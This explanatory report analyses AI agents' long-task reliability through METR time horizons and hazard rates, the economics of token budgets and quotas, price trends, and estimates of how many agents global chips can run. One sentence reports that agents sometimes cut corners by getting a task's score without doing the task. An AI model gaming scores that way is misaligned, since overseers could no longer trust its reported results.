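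Developers can keep the context short in several ways, such as having the agent summarise the older part of its work and continue from the summary. In *The Complexity Trap*, Tobias Lindenbauer and colleagues (2025) compared this with simply deleting old tool results, again on software faults. Deletion halved the cost compared with keeping everything, and solved about as many problems as summarising did. One model solved 53.8% of the problems with the full history and 54.8% with deletion, so on tasks of that length, shortening the context hardly improved accuracy.

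The gains seem to be larger on longer jobs. Anthropic said in September 2025 that deleting old tool results improved its agents' performance by 29% on an internal search test, and by 39% when the agents could also keep notes in files outside the context. In a 100-step web-search test, deletion cut token use by 84% and let agents finish jobs that would otherwise have exceeded the context window. Anthropic sells these features and chose the tests, so the percentages may not apply to other work.

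An agent can also hand parts of the job to *sub-agents*, which start with an empty context and send back a short report. Twenty sub-agents with ten complaints each would read 80,000 tokens in total, compared with 840,000 for one agent. But no sub-agent would see all the complaints, so two of them might give the same cause different names, and the main agent would see only their reports. On Anthropic's internal research test in 2025, a lead agent with sub-agents scored 90% higher than a single agent. Anthropic also found that such teams use about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, compared with 4 times for one agent, so part of the improvement probably came from using more tokens.

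### Errors over long tasks

Even an agent that remembers everything will sometimes make a mistake, and a longer task gives it more chances to make one. If a job has 100 steps and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time and can't correct its errors, it finishes without an error only 37% of the time.

METR measures this with *time horizons*. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has agents attempt the same tasks. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which the agent succeeds half the time. The horizon measures difficulty, and the agent may need only a fraction of that time.

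The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple model to explain the results. Suppose an agent runs the same risk of failing in every minute of a task, counted in human minutes. Failures then work like radioactive decay, and the time horizon is a half-life:

success = 2^(−t/T)

where t is the length of the task and T is the length at which success is 50%. Ord calls the risk per minute the *hazard rate*, and in this model it's constant. An agent that has survived the first ten hours is no more and no less likely to fail in the next hour than it was at the start.

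METR's latest measurements come from Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published on 20 November. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, which cites The Information, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length is doubling every 3.6 months. That puts T at roughly 40 hours. For a task that would take a person one eight-hour day, Ord's formula gives

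2^(−8/40) = 0.87

or an 87% chance of success. A two-week task would succeed 25% of the time, and a four-week one 6%. If the manager wants 99% reliability, the task can't be longer than about 35 minutes.

Sorting the 200 complaints is a short task repeated 200 times, followed by the longer task of writing the report. The work takes a person a week, but it isn't a 40-hour task by METR's measure. METR doesn't count 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a 1,000-hour task, because anyone could divide them up.

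Ord's formula fitted METR's early data reasonably well, and the idea of a chain of steps, any of which can end the attempt, gave a plausible reason for it. By February 2026, however, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, no longer believed that the hazard was constant. Gus Hamilton had refitted the data with one extra number, k, which lets the risk change as the task goes on. In terms of T, the formula becomes

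success = 2^(−(t/T)^k)

Setting k to 1 gives Ord's original model, and a k below 1 means the risk falls over time. A formula with an extra parameter always fits at least as well, so a better fit proves little. Ord was persuaded because k came out significantly below 1 for every AI model, usually at about 0.6. For the people METR had timed, it was about 0.37.

For a worker with a 40-hour horizon, the three values of k give these chances of success:

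| Length of task | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Typical agent (k = 0.6) | Typical human (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 87% | 77% | 68% |
| 40 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 80 hours | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| 160 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% |

So agents do better on very long tasks than a constant hazard rate predicts, but worse on short ones. With k at 0.6, the longest task an agent could do with 99% reliability falls from 35 minutes to about 2 minutes. METR's curve fits slightly better than Hamilton's and gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long, so nobody knows the true 99% horizon, although a lot of useful work depends on it. People with the same half-life as an agent would be more likely to finish a month-long project, perhaps because they are better at noticing and fixing their mistakes.

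Some of the falling risk may come from mixing different tasks. METR found that GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks near that length, always failed another third, and was unpredictable only on the rest. If some tasks suit an agent and others don't, the suitable ones make up a growing share of its successes as tasks get longer, so the average risk falls even if the risk within each task is steady. Running the agent again to get past an error doesn't help on the tasks it always fails.

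*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found another departure from the formula in METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. Among tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, length made almost no difference to how hard a task was for an AI. If the risk per minute were constant, the 30-minute tasks would be much harder than the 2-minute ones.

T is uncertain, especially now that it's long. Few of METR's tasks take a person several days, and METR had no valid timing for 29% of the tasks in the older set, so it used expert estimates for those. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that anything above 16 hours was unreliable on that set, and the November update added longer tasks. *Robustness check of METR's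 time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimates that a systematic error in the human timings, as large as the usual difference between two people, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The growth trend is much more certain than the horizons themselves, because the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

Everyday work is also messier than METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and a result that a program can check. METR compares its horizons to what a new hire could do, rather than someone who knows the project. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures OpenAI and Google have published on their research work. At 80% success, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Some real research requests may be impossible for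 anyone, which would exaggerate the gap, but it's hard to explain a factor of 33 that way. The strongest models still have trouble with judgement. In June, METR (2026) tried Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not find the limit of the model's abilities. But the model sometimes misread subtle instructions, and it chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's office, and none met Epoch's standard for employees.

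So the manager can probably trust the agent's sorting of the complaints more than its report, and somebody should read the report before it goes to the finance department.

### Which human limits carry over

Agents have a limit fairly similar to human attention. A person can follow one line of thought at a time, and an agent writes one token at a time. As the context fills, each new token takes more computation and is often less reliable. Agents also have limited memory, but its strengths and weaknesses are very different from those of human memory. People can hold about four things in mind but keep much of what they learn on the job. An agent can have a million tokens in its context, word for word, but using the model doesn't change its weights, so anything the agent hasn't written down is lost when the session ends.

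AI agents have no equivalent of sleep. If the manager pauses an agent on Friday and resumes it on Monday, it continues from exactly the same text, and the pause doesn't affect its performance. Unlike a tired person, who recovers by resting, an agent with an overfull context needs a shorter one, which takes seconds to create.

Agents seem to have no counterpart to boredom either. People who watch a dial for two hours start to miss things, but an agent that opens a fresh session for each complaint handles the two-hundredth under the same conditions as the first. Agents sometimes cut corners, and METR's staff check their runs for cases where an agent got the score without doing the task. But agents also cut corners on short, novel tasks, so monotony is probably not the cause.

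## How money and quotas limit the use of agents

An agent could run all year without sleeping or getting bored, but somebody has to pay for every hour. How many hours a firm buys depends on what the work is worth to it and what tokens cost. Sometimes the firm or its AI provider also limits use with a quota.

### When to stop buying

Suppose the first hour of agent time, which sorts the complaints and drafts the report, is worth $300 to the manager's firm. A second hour spent checking the figures is worth $60, a third spent adding charts is worth $12, and a fourth spent rewording the summary is worth $4. The manager should buy three hours if each costs $10, and all four if each costs $3. In general, the manager should keep buying agent time until the next hour is worth less than it costs.

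In practice, many firms set a budget in advance, and the budget determines the hours:

agent-hours = budget / (price per token × tokens per hour)

An agent that writes continuously at 35 tokens per second produces 126,000 tokens an hour. If it also reads 25 tokens for each one it writes, which is typical of coding agents, it uses about 3.3 million tokens an hour. At $3 per million tokens, that costs about $10 an hour, so a monthly budget of $1,500 covers about 150 hours.

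Most firms pay less than that. Ramp, which handles corporate cards and spending, tracks what American businesses pay for AI. The average was 68 cents per million tokens in September 2026, according to *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026). At that price, an agent-hour costs about $2.23, and $1,500 buys about 670 hours, nearly enough to run one agent day and night for a month.

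### The cost of one success

A cheap hour is no bargain if the agent fails. In the constant-hazard model, an agent with a 50% time horizon of T succeeds at a task of length t with probability 2^(−t/T). If it starts again after every failure, it needs 2^(t/T) attempts on average. Each attempt costs the hourly cost times t, so

expected cost of one success = hourly cost × t × 2^(t/T)

Here t is the time a person would need, so the hourly cost is the agent's cost per hour of human work attempted. The formula assumes that a failed attempt costs as much as a successful one and that checking whether an attempt succeeded costs nothing.

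Suppose an agent costs $10 an hour and has a T of 10 hours. It needs two attempts on average to complete a 10-hour task, at $100 each, so one success costs $200. A 40-hour task takes 16 attempts on average, at $400 each, so one success costs $6,400. A person who charges $75 an hour and succeeds the first time costs $750 for the 10-hour task, which is much more than the agent, but $3,000 for the 40-hour task, which is less than half the agent's cost.

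The two cost the same when

t = T × log₂(person's hourly cost / agent's hourly cost)

which is 29 hours in this example. Halving the agent's price raises the break-even length by only 10 hours, to 39, whereas doubling T doubles it to 58. At a T of 40 hours, about what recent models manage, the agent is cheaper on tasks of up to 116 hours.

The $6,400 is probably too high, because the risk of failure seems to fall as a task goes on. With k at 0.6, the typical value for AI models, the 40-hour task needs about five attempts and costs roughly $2,000, which is less than the person charges. But an agent will fail some tasks every time, and the manager could keep paying for attempts at those forever, so a sensible manager hands the task to a person after a few failures.

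The manager can also split the long task into parts and have somebody check each part before the next one starts. Then a failure wastes only one part. Four 10-hour parts cost $200 each, or $800 in total instead of $6,400. Checking costs money too, though. If every attempt needs an hour of a person's time at $75, the costs are:

| Number of parts | Agent | Checks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $6,400 | $1,200 | $7,600 |
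| 2 | $1,600 | $600 | $2,200 |
| 4 | $800 | $600 | $1,400 |
| 8 | $566 | $849 | $1,414 |
| 20 | $459 | $1,723 | $2,182 |
| 40 | $429 | $3,215 | $3,644 |

Split into four or eight parts, the job costs less than half the person's $3,000, but with 40 parts, the checks alone cost more than hiring the person to do the whole job. Finer splitting is worthwhile when a program can do the checking, as it often can for software. Some jobs don't split well, because a mistake in one part only shows up when somebody puts the parts together.

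### What firms allow their staff to spend

In early 2026, many technology firms encouraged their staff to use as many tokens as possible, a practice people called "tokenmaxxing". Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, said an engineer on $500,000 a year should use $250,000 worth of tokens. Amazon ranked employees by the tokens they used, and Meta considered AI use in performance reviews (Landymore, 2026, *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending*).

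Epoch AI cites reports that some Apple software engineers could use up to $300 of tokens a day. It estimates that this buys 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7 or 25 million from the cheaper Kimi K2.6. At the speeds those models ran in the spring, one Claude agent would take about 33 hours to write 5 million tokens, so the daily allowance could keep more than one Claude agent or eight Kimi agents busy day and night. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, counting both input and output. Epoch AI estimates that this is around a million output tokens per employee per day, or roughly what one agent writes in eight hours.

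Token bills soon became a problem. Landymore mentions one employee who used more than $150,000 of tokens in a month. A senior Uber executive said that AI had not brought clear productivity gains to match its cost, and Uber then capped each employee at $1,500 a month. According to Constantin (2026) in *Tokenminimizing*, Meta and AT&T also introduced caps, and Amazon dropped its leaderboard. Other firms instead made a cheaper model the default.

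The best-known case from the autumn is the consulting firm Accenture. *Accenture Tells Employees They Can Now Spend Only $29 on Claude* (Cox, 2026) reported in October that a memo had set the amount at $29 a month, when some staff had been using up to $1,000. Anything above $29 has to come out of a project's budget (Stan, 2026, *Accenture caps staff Claude spending at $29 a month*). Accenture denied that this was a firm limit and said the $29 only illustrated "one part of the funding approach" (quoted in Waterschoot, 2026, *AI is getting the travel-policy treatment*). If so, the policy resembles the stopping rule, because a consultant can still run $1,000 of agents a month but has to persuade whoever controls the project budget that the work is worth it.

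Overall spending has not collapsed. The heaviest-spending 1% of firms on Ramp cut their spending per employee by nearly 10% in August, but total spending reached a new high in October, as Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, reports. Spending is extremely uneven:

| Firms on Ramp, October 2026 | AI spending per employee per month | Agent-hours at $2.23 |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | $10,200 | about 4,600 |
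| Top 10% | $801 | about 360 |
| Median firm | $16.32 | about 7 |

The last column is only a rough estimate, because heavy users probably choose more expensive models and some of the money pays for things other than agents. By this estimate, the top firms could keep about six agents per employee running continuously, while the median firm could run one for a single working day each month. Engineering teams account for 72% of the spending that Ramp can assign to a department. Customer support's share has grown fastest, from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October, possibly because firms are introducing chatbots.

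### Quotas and idle nights

A customer with money to spend may still run into a *rate limit*, a provider's cap on how many tokens one customer can use in a given period. Providers need these limits because they can't add chips at short notice when demand rises. By May 2026, Anthropic had reduced its customers' quotas at peak hours and was offering incentives to use its models at other times. Agents can work at night, so this shifts some work to hours when chips would otherwise be idle.

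So far, businesses have made little use of this advantage. In *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, Stevens (2026) looked at when Ramp's customers use their tokens. If agents worked evenly through the week, Sunday would account for a seventh of tokens (14.3%). It accounted for 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 and 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of card transactions. Stevens concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI work during office hours.

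Agents could run for 4.2 times as many hours as people, but most probably run for far fewer than that. A lower token price won't change this if nobody is at work on Sunday to give them a task. The data cover businesses that use Ramp and may miss agents that AI companies run for themselves. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that OpenAI's spending on its own coding agents is rising rapidly.

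### How fast prices are falling

Token prices are a poor measure of what agent work costs, because newer models may do more with each token or use more tokens per task. Researchers therefore track the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) tracks the cost of running AI models on tests of science, mathematics and software repair between April 2024 and November 2025. The researchers multiplied the tokens each model used by the price per token, so a model that reasons at length doesn't look cheaper than it is. Among the models that offered the best value, the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year. The researchers attribute a factor of about 3 to better algorithms, and the rest to cheaper hardware and stronger competition.

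Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimates that the price of a given level of AI ability has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023, based on five tests of mathematics, science and games. Early in 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question, a 725-fold drop. The price of a new ability falls 75-fold a year at first, slowing to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for an ability that nobody else offers.

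These figures describe the cheapest model that can reach a given score. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built an index from 21,024 list prices across the whole market and found a much slower fall. Adjusted for quality, prices fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, but they did not fall at all in the last seven months of that period. Nearly all the fall came from new models that offered more ability at a similar price. A customer who stayed with the same model saw its list price fall by only about 7% a year.

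So a buyer who keeps switching to the cheapest adequate model may see prices fall by something like the factor of 13, while one who doesn't switch saves almost nothing. Even for the first buyer, agents may not be getting cheaper that fast. Answering a science question takes one exchange, but an agent's task may take hundreds of steps and several attempts. Zhu tested whether the quality-adjusted price of a completed task had fallen and could not establish that it had. But that test included only 14 of the 87 models that define the cheapest options in Epoch AI's data, so it doesn't contradict Roodman's result.

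### Why total spending can still rise

Total spending is price times quantity, so if the price of tokens halves, spending rises only if buyers use more than twice as many. Under the stopping rule, buyers use more tokens when the price falls because work that wasn't worth doing at $10 an hour may be worth doing at $3.

*Photons = Tokens* (2026) argues that each tenfold cut in cost enlarges the market more than tenfold. It compares this to James Watt's steam engine, which made steam power worth using in many more places because it needed less coal for the same work. Ramp's data for October suggest that demand responds less strongly to lower prices. The average price per million tokens fell by 21% in a month, while spending rose by 1.65%. If the two figures cover the same purchases, firms used about 29% more tokens, just enough to offset the lower price. However, this is only one month of data,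 and part of the price drop came from customers choosing cheaper models.

Spending can also rise because buyers want more than last year's performance. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of reaching any fixed score fell, but the cost of running the best available models on the tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 per year. The best models were larger and reasoned for longer. About half of the progress on the science questions coincided with higher spending per test. A firm that always uses the newest model may therefore pay more every year, even though it could buy last year's results for a fraction of what they cost then.

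### Demand and supply since May 2026

In May 2026, Epoch AI asked whether the world would soon run short of compute for agents. Google's token volume had grown about tenfold in a year, and so had an estimate for all providers together. Epoch AI expected supply to grow only 3.4-fold a year as the stock of chips grew. If both trends continued at fixed prices and model sizes, demand would nearly triple relative to supply every year.

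Epoch AI estimated that if every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as much as the staff of Meta or Apple, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second. Nvidia's chips could generate far more than that with short inputs, about 20 billion per second, but only 500 million with long ones, which is one eighth of the highest estimate. A shortage would therefore affect agents on long tasks first. Epoch AI predicted that large models would become more expensive, everyday users would move to smaller ones, and firms would keep the large models for their most productive work, such as coding.

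Firms can't use more tokens than the chips produce. When they want more, the price goes up, providers ration access, or customers settle for smaller models that need less compute per token.

Since then, prices have mostly fallen. The average price that businesses pay had already peaked at $1.15 per million tokens in March, and by September it was 41% lower. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, and Anthropic also announced cuts. Prices jumped when the strongest new models came out, but Roytburg reports that they soon fell back. Customers moved to smaller models, as Epoch AI had predicted, and the best models' share of usage fell from about 53% in early August to 45% in September. But customers seem to have switched to save money, while providers were competing on price. Providers facing a severe shortage would have little reason to cut prices.

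Supply has also grown faster than expected. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a November estimate that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw compute grew 2.6 times. The rates differ because running agents depends on memory and the connections between chips, as well as on arithmetic.

The chip shortage had not raised prices for businesses by November, but it still may, because token use is growing quickly and demand for AI chips still exceeds supply. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and its compute spending is growing fourfold each year. AI companies also need chips for training, which leaves fewer to run agents for customers.

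### What scarce compute means for human wages

As long as compute is scarce, its owners will tend to use it where it earns the most. In Noah Smith's example, the doctor keeps the patient even though the AI is five times better at the job, because the AI's compute earns more in engineering. Economists call this *comparative advantage*, and it depends on what each worker gives up by doing a task. The doctor gives up much less than the AI by treating the patient.

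The economist Pascual Restrepo reached a less comforting conclusion in a 2025 model of an economy where compute can do all valuable work. As the supply of compute grows, AI takes over all the work that growth depends on, though people may keep some of the rest. Human wages approach the value of the compute that could do the same work, and workers' share of income approaches zero.

Smith and Restrepo agree about the mechanism but differ on how valuable the compute that can replace a person will remain. Comparative advantage implies that people will have something useful to do, but it doesn't determine how well that work will pay. Suppose five appointments with a human doctor do as much good as one with the AI. The doctor can then charge at most a fifth of what the AI's compute costs, which is $200 if the compute costs $1,000, $20 if it costs $100, and 20 cents if it costs $1. A patient who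 needs one good diagnosis may not accept five poor ones instead, in which case the doctor loses the work sooner as compute gets cheaper. In Smith's figures, an appointment with the AI is worth $1,000 and one with the doctor is worth $200. If the compute costs $800, the AI appointment leaves the patient $200 better off, and the doctor could match that only by working for free.

Smith expects growing demand to keep compute valuable. However, the compute needed for an appointment shrinks as software improves. If algorithms get three times as efficient every year, as Gundlach and colleagues estimate, the price of compute would have to triple every year to keep the doctor's maximum fee from falling. Demand would have to grow extraordinarily fast to raise the price that much while factories are also adding chips.

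The estimate comes from test questions, and the cost of automating whole jobs may not fall at the same rate. The limit on wages applies only when an agent can do all of the work and customers don't care whether a person does it. Where those conditions hold, scarce compute doesn't guarantee people a living wage. A doctor paid 20 cents an appointment would earn $6 a day for seeing 30 patients.

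## How many agents the world's chips can run

Firms decide how many agents to pay for, but together they can't run more than the world's chips can support. The maximum is R/r from the opening argument, where R is the supply of a scarce resource and r is the amount one running agent uses. Researchers have used arithmetic operations, tokens and memory chips as the resource. Their estimates range from about 100,000 workers at one company to nearly two billion agents worldwide, and much of the gap comes from different assumptions about a single agent.

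### Counting in brains

The oldest approach treats the human brain as a computer with a known speed:

workers = operations per second available / operations per second of one brain

In October 2025, Epoch AI worked this out for OpenAI. It used press reports to estimate that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s (an Nvidia chip from 2022 that analysts use as a standard unit). About 44% of them, or 480,000, were running models rather than training them. Chips rarely reach their top speed when they run a model, so Epoch AI assumed that they managed 5% to 30% of it. That left about 10^25 operations a day, and a day has 86,400 seconds, so

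10^25 / 86,400 = 1.2 × 10^20 operations per second

If a brain performs 10^15 operations per second, OpenAI had enough for about 116,000 brains, which Epoch AI rounds to 100,000.

The brain's speed is very uncertain. If the true figure were a hundred times lower, the same chips would amount to more than 11 million brains, and if it were a hundred times higher, only about 1,200. Even an exact figure wouldn't help much, because a language model doesn't imitate a brain cell by cell. Epoch AI guesses that GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, needed 100 to 600 billion operations per token. A session writing 50 tokens per second would then use 5 × 10^12 to 3 × 10^13 operations per second, 30 to 200 times less than the brain's supposed 10^15. Counting in brains therefore greatly underestimates how many workers the chips could provide for any job such a session can do.

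### Counting in tokens

In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) divided the number of tokens GPT-5 produced in a day by the number that correspond to one person's working day. This method doesn't require a comparison with the brain.

Epoch AI estimated GPT-5's output in two ways. First, it divided 10^25 operations by the operations per token, which gives roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. Second, it assumed that ChatGPT sent 4 billion messages a day averaging 4,000 tokens each, or 16 trillion tokens, and added a quarter as much for other companies' software that calls the model directly, for a total of 20 trillion. Combining the two estimates gave a median of 19 trillion tokens a day. That is plausible for OpenAI, since Google's models reportedly processed 980 trillion tokens in July 2025, or about 32 trillion a day, although Google's number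 probably includes text that the models only read.

It's harder to say how many tokens a person gets through. People think much more than they write, so Epoch AI used an estimate of the speed of thought, 380 words per minute. Over eight hours that comes to 182,400 words, or about 240,000 tokens. But a token of human thought may achieve more than a token from GPT-5. Epoch AI therefore also looked at METR's software tasks, where GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on work that takes a person an hour. Eight hours of such work would take 800,000 to 8 million tokens. The choice between these rates changes the result by a factor of 33:

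| Tokens per eight-hour day | Where the rate comes from | Workers from 19 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 240,000 | Speed of human thought | 80 million |
| 800,000 | METR tasks, lowest token use | 24 million |
| 8 million | METR tasks, highest token use | 2.4 million |

Epoch AI combined the two approaches because the right rate depends on the task. GPT-5 can translate a page using far fewer tokens than it would take to write out a human translator's thoughts, but debugging may take it many more. The combined estimate has a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. For comparison, the world's largest employer has 2.1 million staff.

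Epoch AI says the brain method gives a result around 500 times smaller than this, but its own figures give a ratio of 70 (7 million divided by 100,000). The remark may be left over from a draft with a higher median, since the summary of the estimate that Denain and colleagues published mentions "tens of millions" of digital workers, and 500 times 100,000 is 50 million. A fair comparison reduces the ratio further, to about 20. The brains in the first calculation run 24 hours a day and the workers in the second work eight, so 116,000 brains do the work of about 350,000 such workers.

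The METR rate may also count both input and output tokens. At 50 tokens per second, GPT-5 would take more than five hours to write a million tokens, yet METR found that agents finish tasks several times as fast as people. Many of the tokens were therefore probably input that the agent read and reread, which chips process much faster than they generate output. If so, dividing GPT-5's output by that rate underestimates the number of workers.

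The estimate is also too high in one respect, because the 19 trillion tokens weren't spare. GPT-5 was producing most of them in reply to people chatting with it, so OpenAI would have had to shut down ChatGPT to use them all for office work. The estimate also covers only tasks that GPT-5 could do, so it doesn't show that GPT-5 could do 7 million people's jobs.

Since that estimate was made, OpenAI has disclosed the electric power of its data centres, which Epoch AI converts to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Scaling up the old median in proportion gives about 11 million workers. The number goes out of date quickly because OpenAI's capacity is growing fast. Epoch AI reports that it rose from 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 1.9 gigawatts a year later.

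Scaling the number of agents by arithmetic capacity probably understates the growth, because the capacity to run agents has grown faster. Updating last year's count this way would give only about 57% of the correct number, based on the figures in Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*.

### Counting in memory chips

Agents need high-bandwidth memory, which is scarce, to hold the model's weights and their own KV caches. The four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's supply by value in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Forecasts of how much of this memory factories will ship can therefore help estimate how many AI chips companies can build.

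The simplest estimate divides the chips' memory by the size of an agent's cache. At the end of 2025, the world had 1.9 million GB200 chips and 1.5 million GB300s, which together made up roughly 40% of all AI computing power, according to Epoch AI. They would fill about 47,000 racks of 72 chips. If they all ran Kimi K2.6, each rack would have room for around 370 agents with a million tokens of context each, for a total of 17 million agents. With 25,000 tokens per agent, each cache would be forty times smaller, and the same racks could hold about 700 million agents.

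However, these chips can hold more agents in memory than they can run at a useful speed. With inputs of 25,000 tokens, they can write about 6 billion tokens per second in total. Shared among 700 million agents, that is less than 9 tokens per second each, whereas commercial services usually deliver 30 to 60. At 40 tokens per second each, the chips could support only 150 million agents writing at the same time. The number of sessions could be higher, because agents spend part of their time waiting for tools.

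A better count measures how many agents a chip can serve at a stated speed, because a provider that promises faster output must put fewer agents on each chip. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI hardware and models, measures this with a benchmark called AA-AgentPerf, which replays recorded coding sessions and adds agents until the system can no longer meet a target. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open Chinese model, the targets are 20, 60 and 180 tokens per second. At least three quarters of requests must reach the target speed, and 95% must start receiving text within ten, five or three seconds respectively.

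The number of agents a megawatt can run also depends on the chip. On this benchmark, NVIDIA reports that a rack of its GB300 chips runs up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as its older H200 chips. NVIDIA made this comparison itself, at the fastest target, where the newer design probably has its greatest advantage.

Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, summarise the most ambitious estimate so far, which Epoch AI published in October. It starts with projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory from 2025 through 2027 and converts them to the number of GB300-equivalent chips that could be built with that memory. It then multiplies the chips by the number of agents each can run at once:

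concurrent agents = GB300-equivalent chips × agents per chip

Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the world's chips could run 33 to 171 million concurrent agents on the best current models. The same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro. That is 11 to 58 times as many, a larger difference than the one between the low and high estimates for the best models. Stewart describes 1.9 billion as an upper bound that depends on agents using cheap models.

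This approach needs no theory of how the brain works or how many tokens equal a thought. It does rely on a forecast of factory output, and about 15 of the 36 months it covers were still in the future when Epoch AI published it. Li and Bye also warn that chips may sit unused until data centres are built. The estimate leaves out chips made before 2025, but these are a small and shrinking part of the total because sales have grown so fast.

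The count needs a larger correction because it assumes that all the chips run agents, although AI companies need many of them for training and experiments. In their revenue estimate, Li and Bye conservatively assume that 20% of the compute serves paying customers. At that share, the best models would supply 7 to 34 million agents to customers. At 44%, the share of OpenAI's chips that ran models in the 2025 estimate, they would supply 15 to 75 million.

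### From agents to full-time workers

An agent that runs nonstop works as many hours as 4.2 full-time employees. The table applies this ratio to Epoch AI's memory-based estimates. Li and Bye put the number of American knowledge workers (people who mainly work with information) at 100 million. The world's workforce is roughly 3.6 billion people.

| Model | Concurrent agents | Full-time workers, by hours | Compared with US knowledge workers | Compared with the world's workforce |
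|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best models, low estimate | 33 million | 140 million | 1.4 times | 4% |
| Best models, high estimate | 171 million | 720 million | 7 times | 20% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.9 billion | 8 billion | 80 times | 2.2 times |

The factor of 4.2 doesn't apply to the 7 million workers in the OpenAI estimate, because Denain and colleagues already converted a full day's tokens into eight-hour days. But each worker does eight hours seven days a week, or 56 hours, so 7 million of them are equivalent to 9.8 million people on 40-hour weeks.

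Agents may also run for far fewer hours than are available, since people at the firms Ramp tracks still seem to start most AI work during office hours. If agents ran only while their users were at work, the factor of 4.2 would fall to 1, and the best models would supply as many working hours as 33 to 171 million people.

Customers may not want that many hours. Li and Bye calculate that selling even 20% of the compute at current prices would bring in between $2.6 and $5.3 trillion a year. If leading AI companies keep growing their revenue fivefold each year, it will reach roughly $1 trillion by the end of 2027, enough to pay for only about a fifth to two fifths of the agents that 20% could run. Prices would probably fall before so many chips stood idle, and customers would then buy more, but the chips could still have room for many more agents than customers employ.

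### Earlier forecasts

In 2023, Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated how many copies of GPT-4 OpenAI could run on the chips it had used for training. Davidson assumed that training took 3 × 10^25 operations over 115 days, or 3 × 10^18 per second. At 10^12 operations per token, the chips could produce 3 million tokens per second, enough for 300,000 copies at 10 tokens per second each.

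Davidson then assumed that each new generation would have ten times as many weights and ten times as much training data. Training would take 100 times as much compute and running each copy would take ten times as much, so the number of copies would rise tenfold with each generation, to 3 million for GPT-5 and 30 million for GPT-6.

Epoch AI's estimate of 19 trillion tokens a day is 220 million per second, enough for 22 million copies of GPT-5 at Davidson's speed of 10 tokens per second. That is about seven times the forecast, even though OpenAI had less compute for running GPT-5 than Davidson's assumptions implied. The forecast was too low because it was based on 10^13 operations per token, and GPT-5 probably needed 17 to 100 times fewer. Developers had found ways to make models more capable without using more weights for every token.

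Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, predicted in June 2024 that when AI could first do the work of human professionals, the available chips would run perhaps 100 million human-equivalents. He expected them to work at more than ten times human speed soon afterwards. Measured in working hours, Epoch AI's range for the best models starts slightly above 100 million. His hardware estimate therefore looks reasonable, or even cautious, but he was describing agents that could replace a professional.

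The scenario AI 2027, from April 2025, has fewer but much faster workers. Its *Compute Forecast* projected that the leading company would run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI by the end of 2027, each thinking at 50 times human speed. They would need only 6% of the company's compute, mostly on chips designed for inference. Running day and night, they would do as much thinking as 210 million full-time workers, and would be far quicker on any problem that one worker must solve step by step.

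The multiple of 50 depends on how fast people are assumed to think. AI 2027 equates 50 times human speed with 500 words per second, which implies that a person thinks at 10 words per second. If a person thinks at 380 words per minute, the figure from Epoch AI, the same AI would be 79 times as fast.

500 words per second is about 670 tokens per second, or 11 to 22 times as fast as leading models wrote in spring 2026. A million copies would write 670 million tokens per second, three times Epoch AI's estimate for all of GPT-5's traffic in 2025. The forecast still has a year to run. The total output looks achievable based on Epoch AI's more recent numbers, but providers have so far used their chips to serve many customers at moderate speed, because that produces more tokens in total.

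### Adjusting for speed and quality

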